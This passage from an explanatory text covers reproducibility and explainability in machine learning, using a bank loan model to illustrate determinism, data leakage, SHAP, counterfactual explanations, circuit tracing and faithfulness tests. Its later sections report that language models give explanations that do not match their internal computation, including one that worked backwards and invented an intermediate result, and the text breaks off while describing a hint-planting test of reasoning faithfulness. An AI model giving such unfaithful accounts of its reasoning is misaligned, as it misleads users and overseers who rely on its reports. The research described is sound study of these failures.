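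Fixing the seed does not guarantee an identical model. Yuan and colleagues note that results can vary even with the standard machine-learning libraries' deterministic settings turned on. The theory that results vary because cores finish in a different order fails for models that are answering requests, but it is more plausible for training. Thinking Machines Lab points out that one common step in training language models is considerably slower if engineers avoid operations whose result depends on that order. One implementation that avoids them needs 40% more calculation for the step.

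Full agreement takes even more computing time in reinforcement learning, where a model generates answers and then learns from how well they score. The program that generates the answers usually rounds numbers differently from the program that trains the model. vLLM's developers made the two programs agree to the last bit, and training ran 2.4 times slower (*No More Train-Inference Mismatch*).

Outsiders usually can't repeat a run, even if they know the seed, because they don't have the data. Königstorfer and colleagues examined 51 papers that each developed an AI system. About a third provided no data, code or model and didn't say where to find any, and only four specified settings for a deterministic analysis. Some of the links in the papers were dead or led to empty folders. Social media data are also hard to collect again because users delete their posts, so repeating a search may not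 return the original dataset.

Companies that train the leading commercial models generally keep their training data secret. Even models with downloadable weights usually come without the data, so outsiders can repeat the outputs but not the training. How much this matters depends on the purpose, and *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) asks which parts of the process have to be deterministic for a given governance requirement. A regulator checking one refusal by a bank's model needs the stored model but doesn't need to retrain it. She would need the training recipe and the data to find out whether the model would have treated the applicant differently if it had been trained without, say, the records bought from a data broker.

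### When a reproducible result is wrong

People often object, correctly, that a system can be reproducibly wrong. Qin and colleagues say that their definition of determinism does not require correct output, so a calculator that always gives 5 for 2 + 2 would satisfy it.

Data leakage is a frequent cause of such errors in machine learning. It means that a model gets information in training or testing that it would not have in real use. Suppose the bank holds back 10,000 of its 50,000 records to test the model on, and every record includes the number of calls from the debt-collection department. The model learns that these calls predict default almost perfectly, because the department only calls people who have stopped paying. It scores 98% on the test but does far worse on new applicants, who have had no calls yet. Anyone who reruns the bank's code on the bank's data will get 98% again, so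 the result is reproducible under ACM's definition.

In *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science* (2023), Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan of Princeton University collected reviews in which researchers had found leakage, and counted 294 affected papers in 17 fields. By 2024, their online list had grown to 648 papers in 30 fields. They also re-examined studies that predicted civil wars, in which complex models had appeared to beat a much older statistical method. The advantage disappeared when they corrected the leakage. The counts show that such errors get through peer review, but they don't give an error rate because they cover only fields in which somebody has looked for leakage.

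Publication does not reliably lead to errors being corrected either. One of the 28 doctoral students whom Hrckova and colleagues interviewed had come across a published model whose input included the labels it was supposed to predict. The paper was still available, and nobody had raised the issue.

Reproducibility is still useful despite this objection. The student found the leak because the code was available. Outsiders who can rerun the bank's result can also delete the field with the collection calls, retrain the model, and see the 98% figure drop sharply. When nobody can rerun a result, it is much harder to locate an error in it or prove that a correction worked.

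### Checklists and their effect

Many AI conferences and journals now ask authors to fill in a reproducibility checklist. Typical questions are whether the paper gives the source of its data, the code, the training settings, the number of runs and the error bars. The best-known evidence that checklists have an effect comes from NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, which introduced one in 2019. Joelle Pineau and colleagues, who ran the programme, reported that the share of accepted papers with code rose from under half to about three quarters in a year. At the same time, the conference introduced a policy encouraging authors to submit code, so the rise can't be attributed to the checklist alone.

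Publishing more code does not necessarily make results more correct. Hrckova and colleagues describe most such initiatives as one-offs that end when the authors submit the paper, with no later monitoring, and consider their long-term effect on quality an open question. In 4 of their 11 focus groups, students complained about serious bugs or missing parts in published code, so a ticked "code available" box does not show whether the code is good.

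Some evidence suggests that access to data and code helps. *ClaroAI-Bench* tests whether an AI agent can reproduce biomedical papers. Papers with accessible data and code scored 2.9 times as high for reproduction as those with restricted access. Careful authors may be more likely to share, which would explain part of the gap, but it is hard to see how anyone could rerun an analysis without the data.

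### How far chance can move a score

A conclusion such as "model A is better than model B" can also fail to hold up because the test was too small. A benchmark is a fixed set of test questions, and a different set of equally hard questions would have given a somewhat different score. The standard error estimates how large that difference typically is. For a model that gets a share *p* of *n* questions right, it is

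SE = √(p(1 − p) / n)

A model that scores 70% on 100 questions has a standard error of √(0.7 × 0.3 / 100) ≈ 0.046, or about 4.6 percentage points. A rough 95% range is two standard errors either way, from 61% to 79%. If another model scores 74% on a separate set of 100 questions, the gap may well be due to chance. Testers need four times as many questions to halve the standard error, and with 1,000 questions it falls to about 1.4 points. Giving both models the same questions and comparing their results question by question usually reduces the uncertainty in the gap as well.

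In *ClaroAI-Bench*, the agent reproduced 20 of 33 papers (60.6%), with a 95% range of 42% to 76%. That range is wide enough that the agent's true success rate could be below half or as high as about three in four.

The formula covers only the variation that comes from the choice of questions, so a careful tester has to measure the effects of seeds and hardware by repeating the run. On the 30-question competition that Yuan and colleagues used, a model that gets half the questions right has a standard error of about 9 points, and the largest spread they found from hardware and batch size alone was also about 9 points.

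### How well AI agents reproduce papers

Few published results get an independent check, partly because the work is slow and earns little credit. AI agents, language models that can run programs and carry out long tasks by themselves, may change this. How well they do depends heavily on what they start with.

AI agents are best at rerunning existing code. *CORE-Bench* (Siegel, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) tests this by giving an agent a paper's code and data, along with questions it can answer only by getting the code to work. According to Holistic Agent Leaderboard's *Claude Code* page, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 scored 47% on the hardest level and the later Claude Opus 4.5 scored 78%. Some of the remaining failures were mistakes in the automatic grading, and Aigazine reported that Opus 4.5's score rose to 95% after people checked the answers by hand. Holistic Agent Leaderboard lists the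 benchmark as solved on its *CORE-Bench Hard* page.

OpenAI's *PaperBench* (2025) is a harder test, in which an agent has to rebuild the work in 20 machine-learning papers from scratch. ACM would call this replication. Graders score the attempt on 8,316 items. In early 2025 the best agent scored 21%. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) reports that the agent scored 27% and humans 41% on a subset that people also attempted. Qwen's latest figures are 93.0% for its own Qwen3.8-Max, 90.5% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and 88.8% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. The test setup may have changed in the meantime, so the size of the improvement is less certain than the improvement itself.

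Outside machine learning, AI agents still fail to reproduce papers more often than they succeed. UniPat AI's *PAPERBENCHX* (2026) covers 93 papers from fields such as photonics, chemistry and robotics, and requires agents to use each field's own simulation software. The testers delete the agent's results, rerun its program and grade only the new output, so an agent gains nothing by copying numbers from the paper. The best of the ten agents tested fully reproduced 13 papers, and 71 were not fully reproduced by any agent. Average scores for partial progress ranged from 27.5% to 59.1%. A typical danger is that a simulation runs without errors and gives plausible numbers but models the wrong physical system.

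Replication is difficult partly because papers leave out details. Falck, Sabri and colleagues (2026), in *Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research*, describe a paper as a compressed version of the research, from which a replicator has to infer what is missing. They trained a fairly small model to direct a much larger coding agent in replication tasks. On papers from fields it had not trained on, the model beat Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 on 60% of tasks, which suggests that inferring missing details is partly a separate skill from writing code.

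When an agent fails to reproduce a result, what the failure means depends on the field. If an agent that can rerun nearly any code can't rerun the bank's code, the bank's files are probably incomplete. If an agent can't rebuild a photonics experiment from the text of a paper, the agent may easily be at fault, so a human expert still has to check.

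## How explanations of AI outputs are produced

Recomputing the applicant's score of 0.23 confirms that the bank's model produced it, but doesn't explain why. A good explanation depends on who is asking. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (Barredo Arrieta, Díaz-Rodríguez et al., 2019) includes the audience in its definition of explainability, because details that make a model clear to an engineer may mean nothing to a customer.

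| Who asks | Typical question |
|---|---|
| Applicant | Why did you refuse me, and what could I change? |
| Loan officer | Should I rely on this score or override it? |
| Engineer | Has the model learned something it shouldn't have? |
| Regulator | How does the model treat whole groups of applicants? |

The applicant needs a local explanation, which covers one decision, while the regulator also needs a global one, which covers the model's general behaviour. In practice, the engineer's needs get the most attention. In *AI Transparency in Practice*, Molavi Vasse'i and McCrosky (2023) surveyed or interviewed 59 people who build AI systems and have worked on transparency. They focused mainly on accuracy and debugging rather than on helping affected people understand decisions, and they had little confidence in existing explanation tools. Only 19 completed the whole survey, so the finding is suggestive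 at best.

### NIST's four principles

For any of these audiences, NIST's four principles describe what a system should provide if it is meant to be explainable. Phillips, Hahn and colleagues (2021), in *Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, define them roughly as follows:

- **Explanation:** the system supplies evidence or reasons for its outputs or its workings.
- **Meaningful:** the intended audience can understand the explanation.
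- **Explanation accuracy:** the explanation correctly reflects how the system produced the output. Other researchers call this faithfulness.
- **Knowledge limits:** the system operates only under the conditions it was designed for, and only when it is confident enough in its output.

*Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, a NIST report, includes the principles that a system should give reasons for its outputs, that the intended audience should be able to understand them, and that they should be accurate. A bank might refuse an applicant a loan mainly because of her short job history but send a letter that gives her income as the reason. The letter satisfies the first principle, which sets no standard of quality, and the second, because it is easy to understand, but it fails the third. Explanation accuracy is separate from the accuracy of the decision, since the bank could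 be right to refuse her and still give the wrong reason.

The fourth principle concerns cases where the system should not give an ordinary answer. If someone shows a bird classifier a photo of an apple, it should report that it found no bird. If nearly all of the bank's 50,000 past borrowers had salaries, the system should probably pass a self-employed applicant to a loan officer.

The second and third principles can conflict. A complete account of the loan model might be accurate but useless to the applicant, while a one-line reason is clear but omits most of the calculation. Phillips and colleagues accept different levels of detail for different purposes. The US weather service's alert "Tornado Warning: Take Action!" does not explain why the warning was issued, but a longer message might delay people who need to find shelter.

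The methods below can help the bank explain the 0.23, but not its own choice of cut-off.

### Models that people can read

The most direct way to explain a model is to use one that people can read. A rule list is an example:

1. If the applicant missed a payment in the past year, refuse.
2. Otherwise, if her debts exceed half her income, refuse.
3. Otherwise, approve.

A rule-based model takes a loan applicant's data and returns a decision with the rule that produced it. A small decision tree works in much the same way, and the path through its branches is the reason for the decision. An additive model adds up a separate contribution from each input. For example, each year in the current job might lower the estimated risk by one percentage point. If the average borrower has been in the job for six years, an applicant with one year could work out on paper that her job history raises her estimated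 risk by five points compared with the average.

Barredo Arrieta and colleagues divide readable models into three kinds. A person can work through a simulatable model from start to finish. In a decomposable model, a person can understand each part, even if the whole is too large to work through. An algorithmically transparent model may be harder still to follow, but people can analyse mathematically how it reaches its results. A decision tree with 20 nodes is simulatable, whereas one with 300 is at best decomposable.

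Readable models stop being readable when they grow too large or their inputs have cryptic names. A purely additive model also can't represent how one input changes the effect of another, for example that a large debt matters less when income is high. Researchers disagree about whether readable models are less accurate, and by how much.

### Dividing an output among its inputs

If the bank's model is too complicated to read, engineers can use a separate method to explain an output after the model has produced it. This is called a post-hoc explanation. Many such methods require only the ability to send the model inputs and see its outputs. Feature attribution, a common type, takes the model and one applicant's data and gives each input, or "feature", a number showing how much it raised or lowered the output.

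LIME, a well-known method, makes many altered copies of the applicant's data and records how the model scores each one. It then fits a simple additive model to the scores, giving the most weight to the copies closest to the original. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, object that LIME sets these weights by rule of thumb, so the contributions it assigns to the inputs may not add up to the model's actual output.

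SHAP uses the Shapley value, a formula from game theory for dividing a joint payoff among players. Suppose a loan model uses only income and debt to output an applicant's chance of approval. If neither feature is known, the best guess of the output is the average over all applicants, 50%. If only the applicant's income is known, the best guess is 70%. If only her debt is known, it is 40%, and if both are known, it is 45%.

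How much did her income contribute? The answer depends on which feature comes first:

| Order | Income's effect | Debt's effect |
|---|---|---|
| Income, then debt | 50 to 70 = +20 | 70 to 45 = −25 |
| Debt, then income | 40 to 45 = +5 | 50 to 40 = −10 |
| Average | **+12.5** | **−17.5** |

Neither order is more correct than the other, so the Shapley value is the average of the two. The contributions sum to −5, which is exactly the change from 50% to 45%. For a model with *n* features, the contribution of feature *i* is

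φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

where the sum runs over every set S of the other features, |S| is the number of features in S, and v(S) is the expected output when only the features in S are known. The last bracket is what feature *i* adds to that set. The fraction is the share of all orderings in which exactly the features in S come before *i*. With two features it is always 1/2, as in the table.

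Lundberg and Lee show that only the Shapley value has three attractive properties together. The contributions add up to the output, a missing feature gets zero, and a feature's contribution never falls when the model changes to rely on it more. Calculating the exact value can take a lot of computing time, since a model with 20 features has more than a million sets of features to evaluate. *Robustness and Usefulness in AI Explanation Methods* (2022) explains that the exact calculation is NP-hard, which means that nobody knows an efficient method that works for every model. Practical tools approximate it, often by assuming that features are independent and the model is linear.

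**The baseline changes the answer.** The 50% was an average over all applicants, but the bank could just as well compare her with the applicants it approved:

| | Compared with all applicants | Compared with approved applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Neither feature known | 50% | 80% |
| Income only | 70% | 75% |
| Debt only | 40% | 50% |
| Both | 45% | 45% |
| Contribution of income | +12.5 | −5 |
| Contribution of debt | −17.5 | −30 |

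Her income counts in her favour in one column, because she earns more than the typical applicant, and against her in the other, because she earns less than the typical approved applicant. Both columns are correct, so an explanation that doesn't name its baseline is incomplete, and a bank could choose whichever baseline makes it look better.

When features are correlated, an explanation can credit a feature the model never uses. Suppose a model scores high earners at 70% and low earners at 30%, and ignores postcodes. Half of the applicants are high earners and live in one postcode, and the rest are low earners and live in another. A high earner's postcode then reveals her income, and so her score. Lundberg and Lee define the expected output as an average over people who share the known features, so income and postcode each get 10 of the 20 points by which her score exceeds the average. If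 the software instead assumes that the features are independent, it combines her postcode with the incomes of all applicants, so income gets all 20 points and the postcode gets none.

The independence assumption better describes what this model uses. But it requires scoring people who don't exist, such as low earners in the rich postcode, and a more complicated model may behave strangely on them.

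### Finding what would have to change

A counterfactual explanation describes a small change to the applicant's data that would have led to a different decision. It shows her how much debt to pay off, which a contribution of −17.5 does not. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, argue that an explanation should help people understand a decision, contest it, or get a better result next time, and that none of this requires an account of the model's internal logic.

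The method takes the model *f*, the applicant's data *x* and a desired score *y′*. It searches for altered data *x′* that minimise

λ (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

The first term is large when the altered applicant's score is far from the desired one. The second is the distance between the real and the altered applicant. The software raises λ step by step, which puts more and more weight on the first term, until the score is close enough to the target. For the distance, Wachter and colleagues suggest

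d(x, x′) = Σ |xₖ − x′ₖ| / MADₖ

where MADₖ, the median absolute deviation, measures how much feature *k* typically varies between people. Dividing by it makes pounds comparable with years. This distance also tends to leave most features unchanged, which keeps the explanation short.

Suppose the applicant's record shows an income of £30,000 and a debt of £12,000, and that either an income of £45,000 or a debt of £8,000 would lower her risk to 0.20. If the typical deviation is £10,000 for income and £5,000 for debt, the distances are 15,000 / 10,000 = 1.5 and 4,000 / 5,000 = 0.8. The search selects the change with the smaller distance, so the bank can tell her that it would have approved the loan if she had owed £8,000. If she does owe £8,000, the explanation also shows her that her record is wrong.

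A poorly chosen distance can produce nonsensical explanations. Wachter and colleagues trained a small neural network to predict law students' first-year grades from their earlier grades, entrance exam scores and race. With a standard distance that ignored how much each feature varies, the search produced changes such as raising one student's grade average from 2.7 to 8.4 and lowering another's from 3.7 to −1.6. It also set race to values such as 0.3, although the data coded race only as 0 or 1. The researchers fixed these problems by adjusting the distance and allowing only 0 or 1 for race.

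One corrected explanation was that a Black student would have had an average predicted score if the student had been white and had scored 33.5 instead of 28 on the exam. This is direct evidence that the prediction depended on race. The explanations for white students never mentioned race, even though the same network had scored them, so an explanation that omits race does not show that race had no effect on the prediction.

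The search also treats features as independent, though in real life they can affect each other. If the applicant takes a better-paid job, her time in the current job resets to zero, and her risk may rise. Wachter and colleagues reply that accurate models of cause and effect are hard to build and that simple counterfactuals are useful without them. They also recommend giving people several counterfactuals, which seems wise, since she may be able to pay off a debt but not to raise her salary by half. Even then, the advice holds only for the current model, and the bank may have retrained it by the time she applies again.

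### Asking a language model for its reasons

Anyone can ask a language model for the reasons behind an answer and get a fluent explanation. But the model generates it like any other text, by predicting what plausibly comes next, so the explanation may not match the computation that produced the answer.

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) asked Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of Anthropic's smaller models, for 36 + 59, and it answered 95. When they asked how it got the answer, it described the method taught in school, which is to add 6 and 9, carry the 1 and add the tens. They found that the model had used a different method internally. They attribute the difference to the model having learned to describe addition from human writing but to do it through a separate process during training.

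A reasoning model writes out its working before it answers, so the working can at least influence the answer, but it can still mislead. In another of Lindsey and colleagues' examples, the model already had a target answer and worked backwards, making up an intermediate result that would lead to it.

The language model that drafts the bank's letters did not make the decision, so if the bank gives it only the applicant's file and the word "refused", it will produce a plausible reason that may be wrong. The bank would do better to compute the contributions or a counterfactual first and use the language model only to put the result into plain English.

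### Tracing the steps inside a model

Lindsey and colleagues discovered how the model really added the numbers through circuit tracing, which Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, describe in detail. It takes a prompt and full access to the model's internals, and produces a diagram of intermediate steps. The procedure is roughly this:

1. **Build a more readable copy.** One artificial neuron often responds to many unrelated things, so labelling neurons explains little. The researchers trained a second network to imitate part of the model using "features", which here means internal units that often stand for one recognisable concept, such as Texas or numbers ending in 6. For Claude 3.5 Haiku they used 30 million features, of which about 235 were active on a typical token.
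2. **Draw the connections.** For one prompt, they calculated how strongly each active feature affected the others and the output.
3. **Prune the diagram.** Removing about nine tenths of the features typically reduced the share of behaviour explained by only 20%.
4. **Group and label.** People looked at the text that activated each feature, gave it a name and combined similar ones. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) points out how much manual work this takes.
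5. **Test the diagram on the original model.** The researchers suppressed a group of features and checked whether the output changed as the diagram predicted.

For 36 + 59, the diagram showed two main parallel paths. One estimated the sum at about 92. The other worked out only the last digit, using the memorised fact that numbers ending in 6 and 9 have a sum ending in 5. Together they gave 95.

The tests mostly supported this account. When the researchers suppressed the features for "ends in 6", the model kept its rough estimate but confidently answered 98, as if it had added 9 to 9 for the last digit. By the same logic, suppressing "ends in 9" should have given 92, from 6 + 6. The model answered 91, so the diagram is incomplete even for simple addition.

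A great deal of the model's behaviour remained unexplained:

- Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight from about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They add that even these successes captured only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms.
- For Claude 3.5 Haiku, the copy had an error of 21.7% in reproducing the internal activity it was meant to imitate.
- For a smaller test model with 18 layers, the copy's top choice of next token matched the original's on only 50% of prompts, in a test that left out the easiest predictions.
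- In a representative diagram for that smaller model, the stricter of two scores for how much the features explain was 0.61 out of 1.

The method also took as given the model's attention, the mechanism that moves information between positions in the text. This sometimes left out an important part of the computation. Ameisen and colleagues gave the model a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended, with 1945 as option B. The diagram traced the answer "B" to a feature that marks the correct option, but did not show how the model identified 1945 as correct. Four months later, *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) added attention to the diagrams.

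Such diagrams are more credible because other researchers have found similar steps with different tools. When asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, Claude 3.5 Haiku first activated features for Texas and then features for Austin. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced the Texas features with ones for California, it answered "Sacramento". *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) reports similar two-step circuits in Llama 3.1 8B, a model from another company, using individual neurons instead of a trained copy of the model. *ADAG* (2026) uses the same task to test software that automatically groups and describes the parts of a circuit, which could remove much of the manual work.

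*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* introduces the "Jacobian lens", a newer method from Anthropic whose output is simpler to read. It takes the model's internal state at one point and ranks the words that this state makes the model more likely to say, now or later. While Claude Sonnet 4.5 counted to five, the ranked words included "halfway" and "done", which appeared in neither the prompt nor the answer. The lens works only for concepts that fit in a single token, its results are mostly noise in about the first third of the model, and it cannot read most of the model's features.

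Internal tracing is of little use to the applicant because it describes the model's features, and she needs to know about her debts. It is more promising for engineers and for auditors with white-box access (access to the model's internals). But Lindsey and colleagues warn that their method could easily miss the computation that matters for safety, so an auditor who finds nothing wrong has only weak evidence that the model is safe.

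## Testing whether an explanation is true and useful

In its letter, the bank tells the applicant that it refused her mainly because of her short job history. That explanation could be false, if something else did more to raise her score. It could also be true but useless, for example if loan officers who read such reasons approve just as many bad loans as before. Engineers can test on a computer whether the stated reason is faithful to the model, but testing whether it is useful requires observing what people do with it.

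Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, sort evaluations into three levels. For the bank they might look like this:

| Level | Who takes part | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Application-grounded | Real users on the real task | Loan officers decide applications with and without explanations, and the bank compares defaults |
| Human-grounded | Any people, on a simpler task | Volunteers read an explanation and predict what the model will do with a new applicant |
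| Functionally-grounded | Nobody | Software counts the nodes in a decision tree |

The tests towards the bottom of the table require fewer resources, but they are also weaker evidence that an explanation helps anyone. Doshi-Velez and Kim regard a purely computed score as most appropriate once experiments with people have shown that it tracks something people need. Researchers often use only the tests at the bottom anyway. According to the survey *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (2021), application-grounded evaluation is rare in research on language processing because it takes time and each application needs a new evaluation.

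Faithfulness tests also don't involve people, but this is easier to justify, because a person finding an explanation convincing is no evidence that the model really worked that way.

### Removing what the explanation names

If an explanation correctly identifies the inputs that mattered, removing them should change the output. *RISE* (2018) turned this idea into two tests for image classifiers. Suppose a model is confident that a photo shows a goldfish, and an explanation ranks the pixels by importance. In the deletion test, software removes the pixels, starting with the most important, and records the model's confidence. A steep fall, which gives a small area under the curve, is evidence that the explanation is right. The insertion test adds the pixels back in the same order and looks for a steep rise.

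*Making Sense of Dependence* (2022) found that the deletion test favours sharp maps that pick out a small region, while the insertion test favours maps that are more spread out. If a developer reports only one of these tests, the score may reflect how spread out the map is rather than how accurate it is.

A more serious difficulty is that a photo with missing pixels is unlike anything the model was trained on, so its confidence may collapse for that reason alone. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) measured this effect in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*. Their classifier was right on 76.68% of ordinary photos. When they removed 90% of the pixels at random, its accuracy fell to 0.5%. But when they trained a new model on photos with the same share of pixels missing, its accuracy reached 63.53%. This suggests that most of the information was still there, and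 that the original model failed mostly because it hadn't been trained on such photos.

Their remedy, ROAR (remove and retrain), deletes the pixels that an explanation ranks highest from every training and test image, trains new models and measures how far accuracy falls. The basic methods they tested did no better than a random ranking of pixels. Two methods that combine many noisy explanations did much better, but a third did worse than a single explanation.

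Besides taking computing time, retraining means that the test is run on a different model from the one that produced the explanation. If two inputs carry the same information and one is removed, the new model can use the other, so an input the original model relied on heavily may look unimportant. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) also found that the test has a persistent bias related to how blurry an explanation is.

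### Predicting how the output will change

Deletion tests use only the order of the inputs. The infidelity measure from Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, also uses the numbers. It treats an explanation as a prediction of how the output will change, and averages the squared error:

INFD = E[ (φ · I − (f(x) − f(x − I)))² ]

Here *x* is the applicant's data, *f* the model, *I* a change to the data and φ the weights that the explanation gives to the inputs. Suppose that, according to the explanation, each £1,000 of debt adds one percentage point to her risk. If the tester takes £4,000 off her debt, the explanation implies a fall of 4 points. The model's estimate falls by 3, so the squared error is 1. If he takes off £8,000 and the estimate falls by 5 points instead of 8, the squared error is 9. The infidelity is the average of these two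 errors, which is 5, and a lower value is better.

The result depends on which changes the tester tries. Yeh and colleagues prove that when the test makes tiny changes to one input at a time, the explanation that scores best is the gradient, the slope of the model's output at that point. When the test switches a certain random mix of inputs on and off, the explanation that scores best is the Shapley value from the previous section. A company that sells a Shapley-based tool could therefore choose a version of the test on which its tool is certain to score best.

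Yeh and colleagues also measure sensitivity, the largest change in an explanation when the input changes slightly. Low sensitivity is better because two nearly identical applicants should get nearly identical reasons. But a bank that gave every applicant the reason "your financial circumstances" would get a perfect score, so sensitivity means little without a measure of faithfulness.

### Checking explanations of a model that has learned nothing

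Many explanations of image classifiers are saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that supposedly mattered. They often look convincing because they trace the outline of the object. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tested whether the maps depended on the model at all, in two ways:

1. **Random weights.** They replaced the model's learned weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output end, and made a new map each time. A map that explains what the model has learned should change a lot.
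2. **Random labels.** They shuffled the labels of the training images and trained a model until it had memorised the wrong labels. Its maps should differ from those of a properly trained model.

Plain gradients and GradCAM passed. Guided BackProp and Guided GradCAM failed because their maps stayed almost the same even when every weight was random. These maps also looked very similar to the output of an edge detector, a simple filter that marks outlines without any learning. For some other methods, including the popular Integrated Gradients, a viewer could still make out a bird in the map after the weights in several blocks of layers had been randomized, although the map's underlying values had changed considerably.

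The check is easy to run, and a clear failure is informative. If a tool still gives a short job history as the reason for a rejection when the loan model's weights are random, that reason comes from the tool or the data, not the model. Passing shows only that the explanation depends on the model in some way, not that it is faithful to the model.

Even a failed sanity check needs careful interpretation. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) showed that the results depend on the task and the data. Its tests used images with several objects, only one of which determined the label, so a good map would highlight that object over the others. Guided backpropagation passed this version of the tests.

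### When methods and measures disagree

Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists for *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*. Of these, 21 had often seen two methods give conflicting explanations of the same prediction. One described a loan refusal in which bankruptcy counted towards the refusal in one explanation and against it in another.

To measure this, Krishna and colleagues compared the top few features in each explanation. Suppose one method lists income, debts and job history, in that order, and another lists debts, job history and postcode. They share two features out of three, so their *feature agreement* is 0.67. No feature has the same position in both lists, so their *rank agreement* is 0. Across six methods and four datasets, the results varied widely:

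- On news articles, rank agreement was below 0.1 for most pairs of methods.
- On photos divided into segments, LIME and a version of SHAP agreed closely, with a rank correlation of 0.90.
- On single pixels, two gradient-based methods had a rank correlation of 0.001.
- On 1,000 German loan applicants with 20 features each, methods generally disagreed more than on criminal-risk data with seven features.

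The data scientists had no good way to settle such conflicts. In an online study, 86% of the responses showed people using an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or not knowing what to do. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training the model so that different explanation methods agree about it. This makes it easier to choose a method, but methods that agree can still be wrong.

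Testing rival explanations for faithfulness can't always settle which is better, because the tests can also give conflicting results. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) proves that infidelity and two other common measures can rank the same pair of explanations in opposite orders. The other two are *sufficiency*, which checks whether the named inputs are enough to produce the output, and *comprehensiveness*, which checks whether the output changes without them.

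A simplified loan model shows how this happens. It starts every applicant at a 10% risk. It adds 8 points if her income is low *or* her debts are high, with nothing extra for both, and 5 points for a short job history. An applicant with all three problems gets 23%. Suppose the letter has room for one reason, and "fixing" a problem means replacing her value with that of a typical approved applicant:

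| Reason given | Risk if the bank fixes everything else | Risk if the bank fixes only this |
|---|---|---|
| High debts | 18% | 23% |
| Short job history | 15% | 18% |

Debts score higher on sufficiency, because on their own they keep the risk closer to 23% than job history does. Job history scores higher on comprehensiveness, because fixing it lowers the risk, while fixing only her debts does nothing. Neither measure is wrong. "High debts" is the better answer if the letter is meant to name a problem that goes far towards a refusal by itself, and "short job history" is better if it is meant to name something that would have changed the result. With a cut-off of 20%, fixing her job history would have got her the loan.

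Shanklin and colleagues draw the same lesson from eight measures. All of them compare an explanation's claim with the model's behaviour, but that claim is rarely explicit. They conclude that the choice of measure must depend on how the explanation will be used, and they apply this to refusal letters in the United States. Lenders there must state the "principal reasons" for a refusal, and the official interpretation requires these to "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". The rule's purposes include discouraging discrimination and showing applicants where they fell short.

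Researchers at the bank Wells Fargo have proposed a method for choosing the reasons. It combines related inputs into factors, compares the applicant with an approved reference profile, uses Shapley values to divide the difference in score among the factors, and names the largest contributors. Shanklin and colleagues find that the legal setting justifies some of these choices and does not settle others.

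The way inputs are grouped can greatly change an explanation. In the simplified model, income and debts share their 8 points equally, so each gets 4, and job history ranks first with 5. If the bank merges income and debts into one factor called "ability to repay", that factor gets all 8 points and job history drops to second place. The main reason in the applicant's letter then changes, even though she and the model are the same.

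### What a contribution cannot reveal

People often read contributions as advice. If debt contributed +13 points to her risk, the applicant will assume that paying some of it off would help. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove that this can be badly wrong. Here are two possible loan models that use only debt:

| Debt | Risk in model A | Risk in model B |
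|---|---|---|
| £2,000 (baseline) | 10% | 10% |
| £11,000 | 22% | 25% |
| £12,000 (hers) | 23% | 23% |
| £13,000 | 24% | 21% |

Debt contributes 23 − 10 = +13 points in both models. Paying off £1,000 lowers her risk by one point in model A but raises it by two in model B, so someone who sees only the "+13" can't tell which model the bank is using.

The theorem covers every attribution method with two properties, and SHAP and Integrated Gradients have both. The method must be *complete*, which means that the contributions add up to the difference between the output and the baseline. It must also be *linear*, which means that if a model just adds up separate effects, each input gets the contribution it would get alone. There are two further assumptions:

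- The input can vary continuously around the applicant's value, and the baseline includes values outside the range of interest.
- The family of possible models is rich enough to contain functions made of straight pieces with bends between them. Ordinary neural networks of reasonable size qualify.

Under these conditions, for any two patterns of behaviour near the applicant's value, there are models that show the different patterns but get the same contribution. A test based on the contribution alone therefore satisfies

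specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

where sensitivity and specificity are the guaranteed rates of correct answers when the pattern is present and when it is absent. A coin flip gets 0.5 on both, and no such test can beat that trade-off.

The theorem is about the worst case, and real models may rarely behave like model B, so Bilodeau and colleagues trained neural networks on eight standard datasets. They used contributions to predict whether raising an input would raise the output, and whether the model was sensitive to the input. SHAP and Integrated Gradients came close to random guessing. Plain gradients and LIME could do better on simple tabular data, which is what a bank has, but on images every method was about as good as guessing.

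Despite the theorem, contributions do identify the behaviour of a linear model, and the gradient is reliable for small enough changes. Shanklin and colleagues' later account also helps show which interpretations fail. "+13" correctly describes the gap between the applicant and the baseline, but not what would happen if she paid off £1,000. To predict the effect of such a change, Bilodeau and colleagues recommend running the model many times with different values, which is simple and can beat more elaborate methods. The counterfactual explanations in the previous section also come from querying the model directly, so the theorem does not undermine them.

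### Planting a hint for a language model

A reasoning model's written working is harder to test, because it consists of sentences and not of weights on inputs. Researchers have got round this by planting a cause of their own:

1. Ask the model a multiple-choice question. Say it answers B.
2. Ask again with a hint added, such as a remark that a professor thinks the answer is C.
3. Keep the cases in which the model switches to the hinted answer. The hint very probably caused the switch.
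4. Count how often the written working mentions the hint.

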